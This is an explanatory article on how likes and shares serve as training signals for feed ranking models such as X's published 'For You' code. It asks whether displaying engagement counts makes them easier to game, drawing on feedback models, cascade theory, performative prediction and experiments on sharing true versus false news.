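# Engagement Counts as a Training Signal for Ranking Models: Do Visible Likes and Shares Make Them Easier or Harder to Game?

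## How do ranking models learn from likes, shares and clicks?

An engagement count is the number of likes, shares, comments or similar actions that an item on an online platform has received. Social networks and video sites use these actions to train ranking models, which are programs that score items for a particular user to decide which ones appear on the screen and in what order. Officially, platforms want to show people things they will find accurate or worth their time. Nobody can measure that directly across billions of views, so platforms use engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the actual goal.

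Many platforms also display the engagement count beside the item, and displaying it can change the count. A viewer who sees that forty thousand people liked a post may like it partly for that reason, and the platform records that like the same way as any other. Whether the display makes the proxy easier or harder to game (to raise without raising what it stands for) depends largely on how likes reach the model, which is easiest to see by following a single post.

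### From post to score

X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code for its "For You" feed in 2026. Suppose a baker posts a photo of a loaf, and an hour later a user who does not follow the baker opens the app. X has a moment to choose a few dozen posts for this user from everything people have posted recently.

X (2026) describes the steps in the README, the explanatory file that comes with the code. Candidate posts come from a store called Thunder, which holds recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a search component called Phoenix Retrieval, which looks for promising posts by everyone else. Phoenix turns the user's traits and past engagement into one list of numbers and each post into another, then picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. Phoenix picks the loaf post if the user has tended to engage with similar posts. The system then adds further data to each candidate,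 including the text, author details or video length, in a step X calls hydration. Filters remove posts such as duplicates, old posts and posts from people the user has blocked.

The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the August version of the code, reports that scoring narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, of which 35 reach the screen. Facebook's video tab also narrows its candidates in stages. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model first cuts the inventory to about 1,000 videos, and further models make predictions about those.

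The ranking model at X is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from xAI's Grok-1. It takes the user's engagement history and a candidate post, and it gives a probability for each thing the user might do with that post. The README of May lists fifteen such actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking and following the author, but also muting, blocking and reporting. (Readers of later versions counted more: about sixty in August, 31 in December.) The score is a weighted sum:

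score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

X gives positive weights to actions it treats as good signs and negative weights to muting, blocking and reporting. Here is the sum for two posts, with invented weights and probabilities. Post A is the one about the loaf, and Post B is a stranger's sneer at the user's home town.

| Action | Weight (invented) | P for A | Adds to A | P for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
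| Like | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Share | 12 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Report | −150 | 0.0002 | −0.03 | 0.001 | −0.15 |
| **Score** | | | **0.29** | | **0.40** |

The sneering post ranks above the loaf post because the model predicts that this user will reply to it angrily, and the hypothetical platform gives replies a high weight. That outweighs the user being four times more likely to like the loaf post and five times more likely to report the sneering one.

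*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight in the formula multiplies the probability that this viewer will take the action, and that the sum has no term for the number of likes or reports a post has already received. In X's August code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234, which led to a false rumour that one report cancels 468 likes. The weight on reports is large because reports are so rare that a small weight would barely affect the score. Rarity also partly explains the weights of 5 on a reply and 20 on copying a post's link.

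X then adjusts the sum. A post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75 per cent of its score, which puts the loaf post at a disadvantage against original posts from the user's friends. An author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent, and later ones keep less.

### From response to training data

The user either taps the heart under the loaf or scrolls past it. Either way, X adds a row of data recording the user, the post, and whether each possible action happened. Each yes or no is a label, the known answer that training compares with the model's prediction. The usual penalty is −ln p if the action happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the probability the model gave. With p = 0.12 for a like, the penalty is 2.12 after a tap and 0.13 after a scroll. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps, over an enormous number of rows, to lower the total penalty. If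 training goes well, about 12 in 100 of the showings with a predicted like probability of 12 per cent will end in a like.

A like also has a quicker effect that needs no retraining, because it joins the user's engagement history, which retrieval and ranking both take as input on a later visit. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes something similar for Facebook in general terms, where likes, comments, reshares and even just viewing a post help the company predict what a person will care about.

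One person's likes also affect other people's feeds. A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says that X's model learned in training that posts with many likes, replies or reposts may interest others. The comment doesn't support this with an inspection of the trained model, but the claim is reasonable because one model serves all users, so what it learns from some of them can change its predictions for others.

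But X gets no label for a post it never showed. If the loaf had ranked four-hundredth, the model would have learned nothing about whether this user likes loaves, and its low estimate would have gone untested. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a partial remedy in X's August code. The system can take one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, and move it up to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, where users may respond to it.

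### What X disclosed, and where the counts go

X released its ranking code in stages. It published the first version on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to release the code and to publish it again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). That version showed the formula but not its weights, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) noted. On 15 May, X added a pipeline that anyone can run, with a small pre-trained version of the ranking model, and components for detecting spam and classifying posts. In August it released the weights and the filtering systems, which made the codebase roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. An anonymous guide to the repository, *What's missing*, lists what X still held back,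 including the trained parameters of the live ranking model and the way X builds a user's action history. Outsiders also cannot check that X's servers run the published code.

In its May README, X reports that it added hydrators for engagement counts, which means that the system now fetches a post's totals and attaches them to the candidate before filtering and scoring. (The system seems to have attached some engagement statistics earlier, since codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* already mentions this for the January code.) The README doesn't list the fields the ranking model receives about a candidate, so it is unclear whether the model takes those totals as an input or whether only filters and display use them. The README's general description suggests the latter. X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", and that the ranking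 model works from the user's engagement history and the candidate posts. A post's running total of likes would be a fairly typical hand-engineered feature.

There is better evidence that X uses totals outside the formula, though it comes from unofficial readers of the code. The remedy for little-seen posts depends on the actual number of impressions. By early December it also depended on likes, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, notes on that month's release by a user called Mick. Mick reports that early likes help to decide which fresh post X tries out on strangers, and that a post gains one more way to reach strangers at its first like and another at its 32nd. X had also built a 70 per cent cut for strangers' posts that get more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, but had left it switched off. If Mick is right, X uses the totals as thresholds around the ranking model, whether or not they also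 go into it.

### Three jobs for one count

Likes can be used in three ways, which arguments about them often confuse. Suppose a post has 10,000 likes. In training, each like is a separate label recording that one person liked the post on one occasion, and the model compares these with the times the post was shown and not liked. The total can also be an input to the model, which can use it to estimate what the next viewer will do. Finally, the total can be displayed on the screen, where the next viewer can read it and react to it.

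A platform can do any of these without the others. In particular, it can stop displaying the number of likes and still use likes as labels and inputs for its ranking model. So we can't tell from a decision to hide likes alone whether engagement still determines what people see.

Earlier likes can lead to later ones even when the like count is hidden. Hiding the count stops viewers from liking a post because 10,000 others did, but those likes may still have moved the post to the top of the feed, and people tend to engage with whatever is at the top, regardless of its merit (researchers call this position bias).

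### Proxy, target and Goodhart's law

A proxy stands in for a target, which is what the platform actually wants, such as accuracy or value to the user. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks its target well while nobody acts on it will track it less well once people or programs start trying to raise it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point in 1975 about British monetary policy.

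An item's engagement is E = V + D, where V comes from its value to users and D from everything else that draws taps, such as outrage, a pleading caption or bought accounts. If V and D vary independently along bell curves of equal width, then for an item 10 points above average in engagement, 5 of those points come from value, on average. If D varies twice as widely as V, only 2 of the 10 come from value, because the points split in proportion to the squares of the spreads (1 to 4). A feed that keeps the top 50 of several thousand candidates picks the items that stand out in this way. Anyone who learns to manipulate D widens its spread, which makes a high count weaker evidence of value.

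The most direct way to influence D is fake engagement, meaning likes, shares or follows from bought, automated or coordinated accounts. It can do harm in each of the three jobs by putting false labels into the training data, inflating any total that the model or a threshold depends on, and raising the number that real people see. In the invented example, bought likes that raised the model's like estimate for the loaf from 0.12 to 0.25 would bring its score to 0.42, just above the sneer's. Fake replies that raised the reply estimate by only two percentage points would bring it to 0.45. The accounts can also belong to real people. After the January release, VentureBeat advised companies to get employees to engage with an announcement in its first ten minutes to "artificially spike the velocity signal".

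Authors can also design a post to attract engagement, without manipulating accounts. "Like if you agree" is the crudest form. This engagement comes from real people, which makes it harder to distinguish from the kind the platform wants. Publishing the weights may help such authors, a risk that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* raised about an earlier release in 2023. According to Mick, X has begun to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. By X's own description, predicted replies to a post with the reply label do not count towards its rank. The public code does not include the final switch for this, so it is unclear whether it is in force.

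The last route doesn't require anyone to cheat, because a ranking model that selects for high predicted engagement will find items that score well for the wrong reasons even if nobody designed them to. Replies on X seem to be an example. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein of Stanford and co-authors collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but people used them to engage with posts at odds with their own stated values, and the feed appeared to learn disproportionately from them. The study is observational and predates the 2026 code, so it can't show that the reply term caused the pattern.

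However, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in a post added to 404 Media's story that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait. He said X had since given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The August code seems to contain the same change, but with a smaller boost. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the base reply weight of 5 when the user and the author follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large.

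## What changes in the count when users can see it?

Suppose a platform shows the baker's loaf to 1,000 people and hides the like count. Each viewer decides without knowing what the others did, and 120 of them like the post. Like a poll result, that 12 per cent is an estimate. It estimates the post's private appeal, a, the share of viewers who would engage if they saw no count. Each extra viewer improves the estimate at a known rate. Engagement gathered this way is a fixed proxy, meaning that no reading depends on earlier ones. It can still be a poor proxy, because a pleading caption raises a, just as good bread does.

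Once the platform displays the count, some later likes partly repeat the information in earlier ones. A simple model lets us calculate how much information the count loses as a result.

### A count that feeds back on itself

Let x be the share of viewers so far who liked the post. The influence weight, s, measures how far a viewer's choice follows earlier viewers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The next viewer likes the post with probability

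P(like) = (1 − s)a + sx

Take a = 0.12 and s = 0.25, and suppose that luck has pushed x up to 0.20. The next viewer's probability is then 0.14. That is higher than it would be without the display, but it is well below 0.20, so the next viewer will on average pull x down. Subtracting x from both sides shows that this always happens:

P(like) − x = (1 − s)(a − x)

After n viewers, the next viewer moves x by 1/(n + 1) of the difference between their response (1 or 0) and x. The expected change is (1 − s)(a − x)/(n + 1), which is towards a whenever s is below 1. The steps get smaller as n grows, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, so the expected gap tends to zero. *A complete characterization of a correlated Bernoulli process* (González-Navarrete, Lambert and Vázquez Guevara, 2024) proves the stronger result that x itself tends to a, with probability 1, for every s below 1.

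It can take a very long time, though. The expected gap shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1−s). If the audience grows a hundredfold, an early gap falls to a hundredth of its size at s = 0, to about a thirtieth at s = 0.25, and only to about a third at s = 0.75. (A lead from bought likes fades at the same pace once the buying stops.)

The variance takes a few more lines. Let G be the number of likes after n viewers minus na, the number that private appeal alone would lead us to expect. The first viewer has no count to follow and likes the post with probability a, and it follows that G averages zero over all possible histories. The next viewer changes G by an amount e, which is 1 − a for a like and −a otherwise. Squaring the new total gives

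(G + e)² = G² + 2Ge + e²

The last term averages a(1 − a), as for any single yes-or-no choice with an overall probability of a. The middle term would average zero if viewers were independent. Here, e averages s(x − a) for a given history, which equals sG/n, so the middle term averages 2s/n times the average of G². Writing W(n) for the average of G² after n viewers,

W(n + 1) = W(n)(1 + 2s/n) + a(1 − a)

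For s below one half, W grows in proportion to n. Putting W(n) = cn into the equation gives c = 2sc + a(1 − a), and hence c = a(1 − a)/(1 − 2s). Since x − a is G/n, dividing W by n² gives

variance of x ≈ a(1 − a) / (n(1 − 2s))

If viewers were independent, the variance would be a(1 − a)/n. Displaying the count multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − 2s, so at s = 0.25 a count from 1,000 viewers is about as informative as one from 500 independent viewers.

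At s = ½ the formula breaks down, because it divides by zero. The equation for W then gives a variance of about a(1 − a) ln(n)/n, which falls a little more slowly than before. Above one half, the variance falls only as n^−2(1−s). The accidents of the first few viewers now fade more slowly than fresh randomness averages out, so they dominate the count however many people arrive. Working through the equation for W exactly gives these equivalents:

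| Influence weight s | 1,000 viewers are worth | 1,000,000 viewers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 69,000 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 440 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 12 |

For the loaf, the standard deviation of x after 1,000 viewers is 1 percentage point at s = 0 and almost 9 points at s = 0.75. At s = 0.75, two equally appealing loaves could easily end up with 5 and 20 per cent. In E = V + D, displaying the count widens the spread of D, the part of engagement that doesn't come from value. A training procedure that treats the 1,000 responses as independent evidence will also far underestimate the uncertainty in the result.

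### Where the model is too simple

The model is reassuring in one way, since x reaches a in the end. That depends on some generous assumptions. One is that all viewers have the same s. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, let the weight differ between people and show that the average then settles at

a − Cov(s, r) / (1 − average s)

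where r is a person's private opinion and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people with high opinions are also the more easily influenced. Their model concerns ratings, but the algebra is the same for likes. Suppose half of the loaf's viewers are keen bakers, who like it with probability 0.20 and ignore the count. The other half would like it with probability 0.04 and give the count a weight of 0.5. Private appeal is still 0.12, but x settles at 0.147, because the people least keen on the loaf are the ones who copy. More viewers won't remove this error. It also differs from item to item, so it can put two items in the wrong order.

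Another assumption is that influence is linear, so that a small lead has a small effect. Hisakado and Mori (2011), in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, compare two kinds of copying in a vote between a right and a wrong option. If copiers choose each option in proportion to its votes, they only slow convergence, as in the model above. If they always pick the current leader, the vote can settle on the wrong option. When 70 per cent of independent voters choose correctly, this can happen once copiers exceed about 29 per cent of all voters. With 40 per cent copiers, the right option ends up with either 82 per cent of the vote or 42 per cent, depending on chance in the early votes. The second outcome is lock-in, where an inferior item stays ahead because later users keep copying the leader.

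Real people probably fall somewhere in between. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) find in data from several experiments that an option's chance of being chosen can jump when it overtakes its rival, even by a little. They prove that lock-in is possible if the jump is larger than the difference in appeal. If 55 per cent of people choose the better of two equally popular options and 45 per cent the worse, a jump of more than 10 percentage points makes lock-in possible. The implications for a like count in a feed are less clear, because a post there has no single rival to overtake.

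*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the general theory, in which a curve of any shape can replace the straight line (1 − s)a + sx. The share can settle only where the next viewer's probability equals x, and the slope of the curve at that point plays the same role as s. If the slope there is shallow, the share returns quickly after a disturbance. A curve can cross the line where the probability equals x several times, and then early viewers help determine where the share settles.

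Platforms also tend to display a total, while x is a share of viewers. A post's 40,000 likes may come from 40 per cent of 100,000 viewers or 1 per cent of four million. Viewers who respond to the total are partly responding to how widely the platform has already shown the post. The model leaves this out because it gives every item the same exposure.

Finally, the model assumes that displaying counts does not change a. But the presence of any count could change it, for example by making people less careful or more willing to engage with anything. This effect of cue presence is easy to confuse with that of cue strength, which is how high the displayed count is and enters the formula through sx. Comparing high counts with low ones does not measure the effect of cue presence, which requires a group that sees no counts. *How many others have shared this?* (Epstein, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared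 such a group with people who saw random counts on news posts.

### Why people follow a count

One reason to follow a count is that it contains information. If 40,000 people liked a recipe, some of them may have tried it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and separate work by the economist Abhijit Banerjee the same year showed how this sensible inference can mislead a whole population. An informational cascade begins when what people have seen others do outweighs what they know themselves, so it makes sense for each of them to copy.

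Suppose a post falsely reports that a supermarket is recalling its bread. At first, viewers think the report is equally likely to be true or false. Each viewer has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, can see what everyone before them did, and shares the post if it seems more likely true than false.

The first viewer follows their hunch. If the second viewer's hunch disagrees with the first viewer's action, the evidence is evenly balanced and they toss a coin. Suppose both share the post. The third viewer knows that the first share came from a hunch and that the second probably did too. Together these outweigh one opposing hunch, so the third viewer shares the post whatever their own hunch. The fourth viewer learns nothing from that share, so they are in the same position as the third and share the post too, as does everyone after them.

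The first two viewers both share the false post with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and both ignore it with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. Otherwise their actions cancel out and the next two viewers start afresh. The crowd therefore ends up spreading the false post in 2/7 (29 per cent) of cases, compared with 33 per cent for a single viewer acting alone. The majority of 1,000 independent hunches would almost never be wrong, but in a cascade nearly all of those hunches go unused.

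Viewers act reasonably when they join a cascade, because they are right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent if they ignored the others. But joining makes the count less useful to anyone who later tries to learn from it, including a ranking model, because a thousand shares contain no more evidence than the first two. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that this also makes cascades fragile. A little public information, such as a denial from the supermarket, may be enough to reverse one.

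The argument fits a social feed imperfectly. Feeds show who liked a post but seldom who saw it and moved on, so a viewer can't reconstruct the sequence. People also seem to copy less than the theory predicts. Gelastopoulos and colleagues point to laboratory experiments in which wrong majorities tended to correct themselves, although cascade theory predicted that they would last. But the slow convergence does appear in an experiment reported in *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2011). Groups of about 50 people answered a two-choice quiz one after another, with and without information about earlier answers. Convergence became extremely slow as the proportion of people who could copy approached 100 per cent. In a simulation of a million people based on the measured copying rule, the vote could settle at either of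 two values.

People may also follow a count out of conformity. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes people who follow others because they think others know better from people who hide their own belief because going against the crowd is uncomfortable. Conformity doesn't require believing that the crowd is right, so it can occur even on matters of taste, where there is little to infer.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) reports the best-known experiment on what a crowd loses when its members see each other's answers. Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 people answer each factual question five times. Between rounds, participants saw the average of the others' answers, all of the others' answers, or nothing, depending on the condition. The answers of those who received information moved closer together, but the group's overall error did not improve. The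 truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, where an outsider would be less likely to look for it, yet participants became more confident.

Influence narrows the spread of answers here because people within one crowd become more alike. It widens the variance of x in the feedback model because that variance is measured across crowds, and a fresh crowd starting with the same item might agree on something quite different. A platform sees only one crowd, so it can easily mistake agreement for accuracy.

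Later work suggests that seeing others' answers isn't always harmful. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants in total. Whether influence helped or hurt depended on the combination of how concentrated it was in a few people and how the initial estimates were distributed.

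A third reason is that a large number draws attention. It can make someone stop and read a post they would have scrolled past, without affecting what they then think of it. This extra attention adds new judgements of the post to the training data, whereas inference and conformity lead users to copy earlier judgements instead of making their own.

### Position and the displayed count

Hiding the counts does not restore a fixed proxy if popular items still rank higher, because people look more often at items near the top (position bias). Suppose 12 per cent of people who look at a photo of a loaf like it, compared with 10 per cent for a photo of a bagel, but the bagel starts at the top of the list and the loaf in the middle. If everyone who opens the list looks at the bagel and only a fifth look at the loaf, 10 per cent of them will like the bagel and 2.4 per cent the loaf. A platform that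 sorts by likes per showing will keep the bagel on top indefinitely, even though nobody has seen the counts.

In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) simulated this kind of feedback in a market with 1,000 items. They defined an item's quality as the probability that a user would choose it without knowing its popularity, which is close to private appeal. In each of 100 million steps, a user picked an item either by quality or by its place in a popularity ranking. When the ranking concentrated choices on the very top items, the market settled early on a poor order. Popularity helped when users explored moderately far down the list, and average quality was then highest with about 30 per cent of choices following popularity.

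On most platforms it is hard to separate the effect of an item's position on feedback from the effect of the displayed count. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) notes that where votes determine the order, items with more votes usually also have better positions. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, separated the two effects by showing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a list of 100 science stories and asking them to vote for the important ones. Some workers saw the stories in a new random order with no vote counts. From their votes, Hogg and Lerman estimated how appealing each story was and how likely people were to look at each position. Other workers saw the true number of earlier votes, with the stories either in a fixed order or with the most recently voted-for story on top.

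Hogg and Lerman then compared the votes in the groups that saw counts with the votes they would expect from appeal and position alone. Relative to that expectation, stories with displayed counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. The displayed count therefore affected voting, but less than appeal or position, for which the equivalent ratios were about three and four. The factor of two is uncertain because very few stories reached high counts. The top quarter contains only 165 showings of a story, compared with 76,110 in the bottom quarter.

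Story order also affected how closely votes matched appeal more than visible counts did. Without counts, the correlation between a story's votes and its appeal was 0.45 in the fixed order and 0.77 in the order that changed with recent votes. With counts, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.79, and neither change was statistically significant. If these results carry over to social media, a platform that hides its counts but keeps its ranking removes the smaller of the two sources of feedback. They may well not carry over, because the workers earned 12 cents each and had no friends or followers to impress.

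The experiment also gives some evidence on attention and judgement. Among workers who opened any stories, those who saw counts opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who didn't. They opened stories with high counts relatively more often, which fits the attention explanation. They also voted for a larger share of the stories they opened, 65 per cent of those with counts below the median and 75 per cent of those above it, compared with 50 per cent among workers who saw no counts. The step from 50 to 65 per cent looks like an effect of cue presence, since even a low count went with a higher voting rate than no count. The step from 65 to 75 looks like an effect of cue strength. Hogg and Lerman compared the same stories across conditions, so a different mix of stories can't explain the rise, but people who opened a story despite seeing counts may have been keener on it to begin with.

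### Models that change their own training data

A ranking model adds another loop, because it chooses what people see and then learns from how they respond. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict, which it calls performative. For instance, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In this framework, each version of a model produces its own data distribution, which the next version trains on, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution is fixed.

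"Performative Prediction" illustrates how predictions can change the outcomes they predict with a coin whose bias depends on the model's prediction. The same example works for likes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that baking fans would like a certain kind of post 70 per cent of the time if the model predicted 50 per cent. Predictions above 50 per cent move the post up the ranking, and each extra percentage point of prediction adds a quarter of a point to the like rate. If the model predicts 70 per cent, the like rate becomes 75 per cent. Retrained on the new data, the model predicts 75 per cent, and the rate rises to 76.25 per cent. After a few more rounds, both the prediction and the rate settle at about 76.7 per cent.

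Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a point if the penalty for errors is suitably well behaved and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never reach one.

A stable model looks correct to a platform even though it caused part of the outcome it predicted. It predicts 76.7 per cent and the platform observes 76.7 per cent, so the usual comparison of predictions with outcomes can't isolate the model's effect. The effect of a displayed count can be hidden in the same way. If 12 in 100 showings of the loaf end in a like, as the model predicted, some of those likes may still be due to the number beside the heart. To find out how many, the platform needs some variation that neither the model nor the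 count caused, such as the random order in Hogg and Lerman's experiment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the research that followed, also lists work by Gary Cheng, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner on estimating the effect without randomised treatment.

The stable model does not have the smallest error either. In the example, a model that predicts a like rate of 90 per cent causes an actual rate of 80 per cent, so it overestimates by 10 points. Yet its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because people who nearly always do the same thing are easier to predict. A platform that judged its models only by their error after release would prefer the one that made its users' behaviour most predictable, whether or not they got more out of the posts.

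## Do visible counts lead people to share more true items than false ones?

The feedback model in the last section assumed that displaying a count doesn't change private appeal. News is a good test of this assumption because a headline's popularity doesn't affect whether it is true. Researchers can measure sharing discernment, which is the rate at which people share true items minus the rate at which they share false ones. If visible counts increase discernment, shares become a better guide to accuracy.

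Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing whether people see any count (cue presence) with how high the count is (cue strength).

### An experiment with random counts

Epstein and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. They recruited 644 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and 628 finished. Each participant scrolled through 120 posts on Yourfeed, a site the researchers built to resemble Facebook or Twitter, and could like or share as many as they wanted. Ninety of the posts were news items from a pool of 200, half of them true and half false. The other thirty were opinion pieces and tabloid trivia.

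One group saw no counts, while the other saw invented like and share counts on every post. The software drew the number of likes separately for each participant and post, from a skewed distribution with a median of about 20. It then divided that number by a random whole number between 5 and 20 to get the number of shares, so a typical post showed one or two shares. The same false headline might show 9 likes to one participant and 80 to another. Participants' actions did not affect the counts other people saw.

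These are the sharing rates that follow from the published regression:

| | False news | True news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counts | 5.4% | 6.4% | 1.05 points |
| Random counts | 4.8% | 7.4% | 2.55 points |

In the regression, the gap between true and false news averages 0.018 across the two groups and is 0.015 wider for people who saw counts (the interaction). Half of that difference lies on each side of the average, so the gap is 0.018 − 0.0075 = 0.0105 without counts and 0.018 + 0.0075 = 0.0255 with them, or about 2.4 times as wide.

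People who saw counts did not share significantly more news overall (p = 0.23), but false items made up 40 per cent of what they shared, compared with 46 per cent without counts. Epstein and colleagues had expected the opposite. Given 45 true and 45 false items, the average participant shared 2.9 true and 2.4 false ones without counts, and 3.3 true and 2.2 false ones with them.

The interaction is highly significant (p < 0.001), although that p-value may be a little too low, because the standard error of 0.004 is about what 56,520 independent decisions would give (628 people times 90 news items), and decisions by the same person or about the same headline are not independent. In further regressions that allow for this and control for a trait such as age or partisanship, the interaction stays between 0.012 and 0.016 and remains significant at the 1 per cent level. The ratio of 2.4 is much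 less certain than the existence of an effect. Even if we take the standard errors at face value, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to a little over 4, because the smaller gap is hard to measure precisely.

The result for likes is weaker. Displaying counts increased the difference in liking between true and false news by 0.007, which was not significant (p = 0.107). Epstein and colleagues suspect that liking is a more passive act with fewer consequences, so context affects it less. This is a limitation for a ranking model because likes are usually much more plentiful than shares.

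People may also behave differently outside an experiment. The share button on Yourfeed didn't share anything, so nobody risked embarrassment in front of friends, though earlier research found that headlines people said they would share also tended to get more shares on Twitter. All participants were American. Half of the news was false, which is far more than most people encounter and could have made participants unusually suspicious. If the same sharing rates held in a feed where 5 per cent of news was false, false items would make up 4.2 per cent of shared news without counts and 3.3 per cent with them.

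Counts also made it harder to predict which posts people would share and like. Epstein and colleagues had a separate group rate every post on eight features, including how familiar, surprising and believable it was. They trained a machine-learning model on these ratings to predict each post's sharing rate. The model's squared error was higher for the group that saw counts (p = 0.007), and the same was true when it predicted likes. Yet for that group, the model also gave more weight to whether a post seemed true.

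This loss of predictability is separate from the growing variance in the feedback model, because no participant's share changed the count the next person saw. On a live platform, feedback would add to this loss.

### A higher count helps true and false posts alike

In the group that saw counts, Epstein and colleagues found that the chance of sharing a post rose by 0.007 for each unit of the natural logarithm of one plus its displayed shares (p < 0.001). Each doubling of displayed shares therefore added roughly half a percentage point to a sharing rate of about 6 per cent. The increase per log unit was 0.008 for false news and 0.002 larger for true news, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.675).

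If a false post's displayed shares rise from 1 to 20, the logarithm of one plus the shares increases by 2.35 (from ln 2 to ln 21). Multiplying by 0.008 gives a 1.9-percentage-point increase in the chance that someone shares the post, about three quarters of the 2.55-point gap between true and false news. By the same estimates, people would share a false post displaying 19 shares about as often as a true one displaying none.

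Twenty shares was close to the top of the range in this experiment. The procedure for generating counts would give that many to fewer than one post in 200, so the calculation depends on the fitted curve being accurate where there are few data. Twenty shares is ordinary on a real platform, and we can't infer from this experiment what effect 20,000 would have.

The small counts may also help explain why people shared less false news when they saw counts. The fitted curve gives a sharing rate of 4.1 per cent for a false post displaying zero shares, compared with 5.4 per cent for a false post with no count. The curve reaches 5.4 per cent at about four displayed shares, but nearly nine posts in ten displayed fewer than five. True posts displaying zero shares had a rate of about 6.5 per cent, almost the same as without counts. These comparisons combine two regressions with rounded coefficients,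 so the figure of four shares is rough, but they suggest that a low count discouraged people from sharing false posts in particular.

If that is right, counts in the thousands might have increased the sharing of false news without changing the gap between how often people share true and false items. A ranking model that compares posts with one another depends mainly on that gap, but the overall level of sharing also matters for how much false news circulates.

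### Why would meaningless numbers help?

The visible counts were random, so they contained no information about which posts were true, and following them only added noise to participants' choices. The gain therefore can't have come from other people having already found the good posts. It must come from something else that changes when counts are visible.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the counts made people more engaged and attentive. This is plausible because people can often tell true from false better than their sharing suggests. *Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions* (Tang and Millet, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 271 participants correctly identified 77 per cent of real news posts and 57 per cent of fake ones. In earlier work cited by Epstein and colleagues, merely asking people about accuracy made them share less of the news they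 could recognise as false. Anything that makes people stop and think might therefore bring what they share closer to what they believe.

One way to test the attention explanation is to check whether people looked at posts for longer when they saw counts. Yourfeed recorded how long each post stayed in view. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) analysed these times in *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement*, for what appear to be the same 628 participants. They did not compare people who saw counts with people who didn't, so the attention explanation remains a guess.

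People spent longer on sensational posts, even though they were more likely to engage with credible ones. The longer someone looked at a post, the more likely they were to like or share it, and this link was stronger for sensational posts. More attention could therefore go to sensational posts and lead people to share them, which slightly weakens the case that visible counts lead people to share more true items than false ones.

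The difference may also come from unusual behavior in the group without counts. A feed with no numbers may look so unlike social media that people treat it as a list of headlines in a survey and click more carelessly. If so, some of the difference would fade as users got used to hidden counts. An experiment in which people scroll through one feed once can't distinguish this from a lasting effect.

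### A game that seemed to show the opposite

*Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study used an online game called Fakey, which imitated a Facebook or Twitter feed. Players saw articles in batches of ten, five from mainstream outlets and five from sites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. They earned points by liking or sharing the mainstream articles and by pressing a "Fact Check" button on the others. Each article displayed a random number, up to one million, for its likes and shares combined.

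Over 19 months, about 8,600 players saw some 120,000 articles. When an article from an unreliable site displayed a higher engagement count, players liked or shared it more often (a correlation of 0.97) and fact-checked it less often (−0.97). The correlations were weaker for mainstream articles, at 0.66 and −0.62. Avram and colleagues concluded that platforms should rethink how they display counts.

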